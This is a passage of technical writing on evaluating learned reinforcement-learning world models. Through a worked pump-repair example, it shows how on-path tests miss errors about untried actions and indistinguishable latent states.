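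In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate actions together with videos of their consequences. In a controlled comparison of actions from the same state, choosing at random succeeded 68.9 percent of the time, and choosing well succeeded 79.2 percent of the time. Selection rules based on visual quality, physical consistency or apparent progress missed much of this gain because they often failed to identify, from the generated videos, the useful actions the models had proposed.

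Benchmarks can also vary the setting. When Maes and colleagues changed only the background colour in PushT, one model's success rate fell from 50.8 to 6.0 percent, which shows that the model depends on an irrelevant detail. Finding errors about neglected actions requires changing the actions or policies instead.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose engineers want to evaluate a pump model that learned from rewards and values. Most of its data come from pumps that kept running after they wore out. The data also include a few trial repairs, but those records end after the first run following the repair, before another reward could show whether the pump had worn out again. The model is right about unrepaired pumps, but it predicts that a repaired pump always wears out during its first run, when the true probability is 0.2.

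Wear also takes two equally common forms, leaks and noise. With either one, the reward for running drops to 4, so the model represents both with the same latent state.

The engineers declare that the model's use is to decide whether to run or repair worn pumps. It has to cover every deterministic policy, with the original rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$. The declaration requires them to test repairs even though the current policy never makes any. They test the model from a worn pump:

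| Test | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| current policy: always run | 40 | 40 |
| actions: repair, run | 4 | 4 |
| actions: repair, run, run | 7.2 | 11.1 |
| held-out policy: repair every worn pump | 21.1 | 64.4 |
| changed reward: always run a leaking pump | −10 | −60 |

The on-path value error is zero, which shows that the model can evaluate the current policy. A nonzero error would mean that the model is unreliable even where it has the most data. The exploitability gap is also zero, because always running is the best policy according to the model. That test detects policies that the model overrates, so it misses the policy that the model underrates here, which the agent never tries.

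The unlikely action sequences reveal the model's error. The model predicts the correct total reward for a repair followed by one run, so a two-step test would miss the error. When a second run is added, the prediction is off by about 3.9. If the engineers weighted sequences by how often the current policy takes them, this error would have a weight of zero. Three trials would have a 99.2 percent chance of exposing it, because in each trial the second run after a repair has an 80 percent chance of yielding a reward of 10 when the model predicts 4.

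The held-out policy shows that the error affects the decision, because the model ranks repairing every worn pump below always running, even though repairing is worth more. If the model had predicted 50 instead of 21.1, it would still be off by 14.4 but would rank the two policies correctly. The choice of held-out policy also matters. He et al. tested MuZero models on policies from other points in training, but here, earlier policies that all ran worn pumps would not have revealed the error.

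In the last test, the engineers change the reward for running a leaking pump from 4 to −6. They keep the latent states and transitions fixed and train only a new reward predictor. Because the model doesn't distinguish leaks from noise, the best prediction for any worn pump is the average reward, −1. Always running then has a predicted value of −10, while the true value is −60 for a leaking pump and 40 for a noisy one. The prediction is correct on average, so the engineers have to report results for leaking and noisy pumps separately to see the error.

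This result shows that the model isn't ready for the new task, but it doesn't count against the declared use, which covers only the original rewards. Longer records of repaired pumps could correct the prediction about repairs. The error about leaks would remain until the engineers retrained the encoder to tell the two kinds of wear apart.
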